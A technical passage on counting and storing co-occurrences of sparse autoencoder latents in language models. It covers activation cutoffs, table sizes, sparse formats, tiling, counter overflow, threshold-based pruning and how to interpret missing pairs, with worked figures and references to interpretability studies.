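The sum doesn't preserve relative strength either. A token with strengths of 8 and 2 adds 16, and so does one with strengths of 2 and 8. To distinguish "many of" from "almost all of", a researcher must examine the individual activations, as Clarke and colleagues did after using binary counts to find where to look.

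### Storing everything and varying the cutoff

Storing every nonzero activation with its strength lets you compare cutoffs without rerunning the language model. Adding the strengths as 2-byte values roughly doubles the file size. The earlier estimate for the Gemma 2 27B case was six seconds per count, so counting at ten cutoffs would take at most about a minute once the activations are loaded.

A shortlist of pairs doesn't even require a separate count for each cutoff. For each shared token, the program divides both activations by their latents' reference strengths, such as a high percentile, and keeps the smaller result. The co-occurrence count at any cutoff is the number of these values above it. For example:

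| Shared token | Latent i | Latent j | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The count is 4 with no cutoff, 2 with a cutoff of 0.2 and 1 with a cutoff of 0.35. Sorting the smaller values once gives the count for every cutoff. Sorting each latent's own activations likewise gives the frequencies needed for lift and Jaccard similarity.

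The sweep can't go below the SAE's own threshold, because JumpReLU and TopK SAEs set many positive encoder values to zero before the program stores anything. Studying those values requires another run that saves the encoder's output before that step.

A report of such a sweep should include the following:

- The rule for the cutoff, the text used to set it, and whether any percentiles include zeros.
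- The typical share of activations kept per latent, its range, and the number of latents that lose all their activations.
- The number of pairs that still share enough tokens for a reliable estimate, such as ten.
- The similarity measure at each cutoff, next to the value expected by chance.

The chance value matters because a higher cutoff makes every latent rarer, which lowers the Jaccard similarity even between unrelated latents. In the example with 10,000 and 8,000 activations, the Jaccard similarity expected by chance is about 0.0045. It falls to about 0.0022 if a cutoff removes half of each latent's activations.

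*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a useful example of using Jaccard similarity to check whether the latents of a new type of SAE duplicate those of an ordinary one. To account for how rarely latents are active, it also computes the similarity for 20 random sets of tokens of the same size as each latent's own set, and finds that rarity explains part of the low similarity. Because the new SAE can produce negative values, the paper repeats the analysis with three definitions of "active": nonzero, positive and negative activations.

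If the counts are used for clustering, the clusters should also be compared across cutoffs. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index to check whether their clusters stayed similar when other settings changed, such as the size of the text window. The index is 1 for identical groupings and close to 0 for groupings that agree only by chance. Calculating it between cutoffs would show whether groups of latents stay together as the cutoff rises.

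Pairs that rank high at every cutoff are the safest to report. If a pair ranks high only when weak activations are included, the tokens on which one latent is weak are worth inspecting. They may form a recognisable category, like the phrases between "some of" and "all of", or have nothing in common.

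## How large is the table of counts, and what can be dropped from it?

The full table of counts has a cell for every pair of latents, so it can be huge even when activations are sparse. It takes 2.4 GB for an SAE with 24,576 latents and 4.4 TB for one with about a million. A program can save much of this space without losing anything by storing each pair once, building the table in pieces, and skipping pairs that can't reach a chosen threshold. Most published projects also discard weak scores, so a missing pair may be unrelated, too rare to judge, or just below the threshold.

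### The size of the full table

With a 4-byte count in each cell, the full table takes 4m² bytes:

| Latents (m) | Full table | One side of the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| 24,576 | 2.4 GB | 1.2 GB |
| 65,536 | 17 GB | 8.6 GB |
| 131,072 | 69 GB | 34 GB |
| 1,048,576 | 4.4 TB | 2.2 TB |
| 16 million | 1 PB | 0.5 PB |

The table for a single SAE is symmetric, so it is enough to store one side of the diagonal and m counters for the latents' own frequencies. If the latents are numbered from 0, the count for latents i and j, with i smaller than j, can go in position j(j − 1)/2 + i of one long array. The pairs (0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 2) and (0, 3) then occupy positions 0 to 3. With 131,072 latents there are 8.6 billion positions, so the position has to be an 8-byte integer.

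For Gemma 2 27B, the activations on 10 million tokens take 5.4 GB, and even half of the table is six times as large. The activations grow with the text but the table doesn't, so the activations reach the size of the full table at about 130 million tokens.

### How many cells hold a count

Each addition fills at most one empty cell, so the number of nonzero cells can't exceed the smaller of m² and Σk². If every token has k active latents, these two limits are equal at about (m/k)² tokens. For the Gemma case that is 957,000 tokens, so with 10 million tokens this bound doesn't rule out a completely full table. For an SAE with 1,048,576 latents and 64 active per token, it is 268 million tokens, so with 10 million tokens at most 3.7% of the cells can be nonzero.

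If 134 latents are active on each token, a latent active on 200 tokens can co-occur with at most about 26,600 others, so its row in the Gemma table is at least 80% empty. Rows for common latents may be full.

Real tables are much emptier than the bound allows, because the same pairs recur. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one SAE on the input of a feed-forward block and another on its output, with 32 latents active in each. In one test, 10 million tokens produced 10.24 billion input-output pairs, which is 10 million × 32². Separate statistics from 10,000 web documents show how often each pair occurred, among pairs that occurred at least once:

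| Model | Median count | Mean count | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 3 | 179 | 5,850 |
| Pythia-160m | 2 | 63 | 2,290 |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 119 | 2,150 |

The mean count per nonzero cell was 119, so there were 1/119 as many nonzero cells as additions. The medians show that at least half of the nonzero cells hold a count of 6 or less, and that a few very frequent pairs account for most of the additions.

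### Storing only the nonzero cells

A sparse table can be stored as a list of triples, one for each nonzero pair, containing two latent indices and a count. At 4 bytes per number, each triple takes 12 bytes, while the half table uses 4 bytes for every possible pair. Triples save space when fewer than a third of the pairs are nonzero. CSR stores the first latent's index only once per row, so it needs about 8 bytes per nonzero pair and saves space when fewer than about half of the pairs are nonzero.

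A program can't easily insert new pairs into a sorted list while it counts. A hash table avoids this problem by computing each pair's storage position from its two latent indices, but it needs spare slots to stay fast. If half the slots are empty, each stored pair takes 24 bytes, and the hash table is smaller than the half table only when fewer than a sixth of the pairs have nonzero counts.

Storing the counts in sorted batches avoids the spare slots. The program counts the pairs in each batch of text, sorts the resulting triples, and writes them to disk. It later merges the batches, adding up the counts of any pair that appears in more than one.

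For the SAE with a million latents, 10 million tokens produce about 20 billion additions to the half table. The triples would take 242 GB if every pair occurred only once, or 2.4 GB if each pair occurred 100 times on average. The half table takes 2.2 TB in either case. The actual size of the triples depends on the SAE and the text, so it's worth measuring on a sample first.

### Building the table in tiles

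A program can compute a table that doesn't fit in memory by splitting it into tiles. It divides the latents into groups and counts the pairs between two groups at a time. With 131,072 latents in eight groups of 16,384, each tile takes 1.07 GB. There are 64 tiles, but the table is symmetric, so the program only has to compute 36.

The number of useful additions stays the same, because each pair belongs to one tile. The extra work is reading the activations repeatedly. If each group has its own file, the program can hold one group in memory while it reads the others in turn. The 36 tiles then take 36 file reads, which add up to 4.5 times the full data. In the Gemma case that is about 24 GB, which takes 12 seconds to read from a drive at 2 GB a second. With a million latents in 64 groups, there are 2,080 tiles and the program reads 32.5 times the full data.

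Once a tile is complete, the program can convert its counts to similarities, save the pairs of interest, and reuse the memory. Besides the counts, the conversion needs only the latents' frequencies, which a quick first pass provides. With Gustavson's row-by-row method, the program can do the same with each row before starting the next, and a row for a million latents takes only 4.2 MB.

### Counters that stop counting

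Floating-point counters stop increasing at the limits given earlier, which are 16,777,216 for 4-byte numbers, 2,048 for float16 and 256 for bfloat16. Adding 1 at the limit gives a result halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rounding rule returns it to the old value without any error message. A latent active on 0.1% of tokens reaches the float16 limit after about 2 million tokens and the bfloat16 limit after about 256,000.

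Stalled counters can make unrelated latents look identical. Suppose two independent latents are active on 20% and 10% of a billion tokens. They should be active together on 20 million tokens and have a Jaccard similarity of 0.07. With 4-byte floating-point counters, the two individual counts and the shared count all stop at 16,777,216, so the computed similarity is 1.

Adding counts in batches rather than one at a time delays rounding errors in four-byte floating-point totals but doesn't prevent them. Just above 16,777,216, the format can represent only even numbers, and the gaps widen as the total grows. Four-byte unsigned integers take the same space and avoid the problem in all but the longest texts.

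A program can add up each row in 4-byte counters, then save the counts as 2-byte unsigned integers and list separately any that are too large. A 2-byte unsigned integer holds counts up to 65,535. The Gemma case has 180 billion additions in total, so at most 2.7 million of its 17 billion cells can exceed that limit. Saving 2-byte integers halves the table to 34 GB, or 17 GB if the program stores only one side of the diagonal.

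### Skipping pairs without losing anything

Some latents never activate on the sampled text, so we can drop their rows and columns. If 15% of latents are inactive, dropping them shrinks the table by 28%.

Setting a minimum count for pairs saves more space. Two latents can't share more tokens than the rarer one has, so any latent that fires on fewer tokens than the minimum can be dropped. *Frequent Itemsets*, a chapter of *Mining of Massive Datasets*, describes the A-Priori algorithm, which applies this rule to sets of any size, as Eclat does. Lecture slides by Kang apply it to pairs in two passes. The first pass counts single items, and the second counts only pairs in which both items are frequent. Renumbering the frequent items consecutively keeps the table compact, and a separate list maps the new numbers back to the originals.

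In the Gemma 2 9B SAE mentioned earlier, 30% of latents were active at most 200 times, so a researcher who requires more than 200 joint activations can drop those latents and halve the table. A minimum of ten joint activations would remove fewer latents.

Jaccard similarity has a stricter limit. If latent i is the rarer of the two, they share at most n_i tokens, and at least one of them is active on at least n_j tokens, so

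Jaccard ≤ n_i / n_j

With a threshold of 0.1, the program needs to compare a latent that has 10,000 activations only with latents that have between 1,000 and 100,000. If latents' activation counts are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 100 to 1 million, the program can skip 56% of pairs at a threshold of 0.1 and 86% at 0.5.

If the latents are numbered from rarest to most common, dropping pairs also saves time. The remaining pairs form a band along the diagonal, so the program can skip whole tiles far from it. In the example with eight groups, a threshold of 0.1 eliminates 15 of the 36 tiles. In the token-by-token method, the program can stop the inner loop as soon as it reaches a latent too common to match the current one.

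The threshold also determines how many tokens a pair must share. Rearranging the Jaccard formula for a threshold t gives

c_ij ≥ t(n_i + n_j) / (1 + t)

Two latents with 10,000 and 8,000 activations must share at least 3,000 tokens to reach a Jaccard similarity of 0.2. A program that intersects their posting lists can stop once the number of matches found plus the number of entries left in either list falls below 3,000.

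Other measures give weaker limits. For rare latents, correlation can't exceed about √(n_i/n_j), so a threshold of 0.1 excludes only pairs whose frequencies differ by more than a factor of 100, which are 25% of pairs in the example above. Lift can't exceed T/n_j, which excludes pairs containing a very common latent but hardly any pairs of rare ones. Each limit is exact only for the chosen measure and threshold, so lowering the threshold later requires another count.

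Storing counts instead of scores also saves space. Balcells and colleagues' results take up 100 GB and contain four measures, three of which can be computed from one table of counts and the latents' frequencies. Keeping that table and the fourth measure, Pearson correlation, would take about 53 GB and lose no information.

### Discarding weak scores

Balcells and colleagues set every score below 0.1 to zero because they didn't use such small values in later steps. Zeros save space only in a sparse or compressed format, since an ordinary array stores them like any other number. The cutoff also removes all negative correlations, including those between common latents that rarely activate together.

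A threshold of 0.1 drops different links depending on the measure. If a general latent for animals is active on 10,000 tokens, and 20 specific latents are each active on 500 of those tokens and nowhere else, each specific latent has a Jaccard similarity of 0.05 with the general one, so the threshold drops all 20 links. A one-directional measure, the fraction of a specific latent's tokens on which the general latent is also active, would be 1 for each link and keep them all.

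*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) looks for families of this kind. It normalises the co-occurrence counts by the latents' frequencies before applying a threshold. Even within a family, most counts are close to zero, because the specific latents co-occur with the general one but rarely with each other. A clustering method that requires every member of a group to co-occur with every other could miss such families.

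Researchers have chosen thresholds in different ways. Balcells and colleagues used human judgement to set the correlation above which a latent counts as passing unchanged from one layer to the next. They started at 0.5, read the written explanations of random pairs near that value, and judged whether the two latents meant the same thing. They then raised or lowered the threshold accordingly and repeated the process, ending at about 0.95. This suits a search for duplicates, but it relied on explanations that they found were often inaccurate.

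Clarke and colleagues used a binary search to choose the threshold for dropping links, keeping clusters within the limit of 200 latents described earlier. Their table had a very large number of weak links, and most latents had no links left after the threshold was applied. The drawback is that one large group determines the threshold for the whole SAE, so a link can be dropped because of latents unrelated to it.

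One of Clarke and colleagues' clusters contains latents for the months of the year but none for May, although the SAE has a latent that seems to respond to May. The pruned graph doesn't show whether that latent rarely co-occurs with the others or falls just below the threshold. In a similar case, a cluster of number words lacked "one". They could check this case only because they still had the co-occurrence rates, and they found that the latent for "one" did co-occur very little with the others.

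Keeping a fixed share of pairs makes the size of the result predictable. *Anatomy of Post-Training* keeps the top 1% of pairs by normalised mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether one latent is active reveals about the other. For 65,536 latents, that is about 21 million pairs, or 260 MB stored as triples. The paper then groups the latents and drops groups with fewer than four members. Mutual information can also be high for latents that co-occur less often than chance would predict. Two latents with densities of 30% and 40% that never co-occur score 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a pair that is kept doesn't necessarily co-occur.

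Another option is to keep only each latent's strongest neighbours. With 20 neighbours each, 131,072 latents need just 21 MB. Every latent that co-occurs with anything keeps some links, even if they are all weak. A common latent may be in a rare latent's top 20 when the rare latent isn't in the common one's, so the program must either keep links that appear in only one latent's list or require them to appear in both.

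*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs* combines this method with a filter on the latents. It shortlists 30,000 latents that look relevant to the biology textbook, then narrows the list further before counting pairs. A table for 30,000 latents takes at most 3.6 GB. The counts among the remaining latents are exact, because removing a latent doesn't affect the counts of pairs that don't include it. But their lists of strongest neighbours change, because other latents take the places of the removed ones.

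Links can also be redundant. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* builds a graph by thresholding co-activation at 0.9, then applies transitive reduction. If the graph links animal to dog, dog to poodle, and animal to poodle, this step removes the last link because the other two already connect animal and poodle. The reduced graph is easier to read but no longer shows whether animal and poodle passed the threshold directly.

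### What an empty cell means

Before any pruning, an empty cell means that two latents never co-occurred in the sampled text. How informative this is depends on how often they would co-occur by chance. The table assumes 10 million tokens and two equally common latents. The last column gives the highest lift at which the cell would still be empty 5% of the time.

| Activations of each latent | Shared tokens expected by chance | Probability of an empty cell if independent | Highest plausible lift |
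|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.004 | 99.6% | 750 |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 67% | 7.5 |
| 10,200 | 10.4 | 0.003% | 0.29 |

If two latents have 200 activations each, an empty cell is almost no evidence that they co-occur less often than chance, because they could co-occur hundreds of times more often than chance and still have a count of zero in this sample. With 10,200 activations each, an empty cell strongly suggests that they co-occur less often than chance. These figures are calculated as if tokens were independent, but activations cluster within documents, so an empty cell is weaker evidence than the figures suggest.

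The SAE's design can also cause empty cells. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* usually found an empty graph for SAEs that select latents one after another. It suggests that selecting latents this way can reduce co-activation between similar ones.

Balcells and colleagues treated pairs with ten or fewer joint activations as never co-occurring. The share of such pairs fell from 96% at 2 million tokens to 86% at 10 million, which shows how much the result depends on the length of the text. A pair that shares three tokens in 2 million would be expected to share 15 in 10 million, so it would pass the cutoff even though the latents behave as before. Even at 10 million tokens, only about 85 million of the 604 million pairs had more than ten joint activations.

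The results file should therefore distinguish pairs that never co-occurred from pairs that the program skipped or pruned. Saving the latents' frequencies, the number of tokens and the pruning rule is usually enough to tell them apart, and takes almost no space.

### Does a small average difference settle the matter?

Balcells and colleagues chose 10 million tokens because the correlations from that sample differed by only 0.00019 on average from those at 100 million. The sets of feature pairs left without a correlation value also overlapped by 97.7% between the two samples.

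The mean difference of 0.00019 shows that the typical cell barely changed, but the typical cell is close to zero in both tables. The mean difference would be the same if one pair in 1,000 had changed by 0.19 and the rest not at all, and about 600,000 correlations would then have changed substantially.

The most interesting pairs are even fewer. If each of the 24,576 latents has one best match in the next layer, these matches make up 0.004% of the table. If they all changed by 0.5, the mean difference would rise by only 0.00002. There is no evidence that the best matches changed this much, but the mean can't rule it out. Balcells and colleagues also plot the distribution of the differences, which is more informative but still combines common and rare pairs.

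A better test would compare only pairs that score above 0.1 in at least one of the two tables, and group them by number of joint activations. Pairs with few joint activations should vary most. If joint activations are independent, a count of 10 has a typical sampling error of about 32%, and a count of 100 has about 10%.

More text would reduce this error, but Balcells and colleagues said their method took too long to run on billions of tokens. With sparse products, counting is no longer the slowest step. At the H100 rate used earlier, counting over a billion tokens would take about half an hour for all 11 pairs of layers, while running GPT-2 small and its SAEs would take nearly nine hours at 10 trillion multiply-adds a second.
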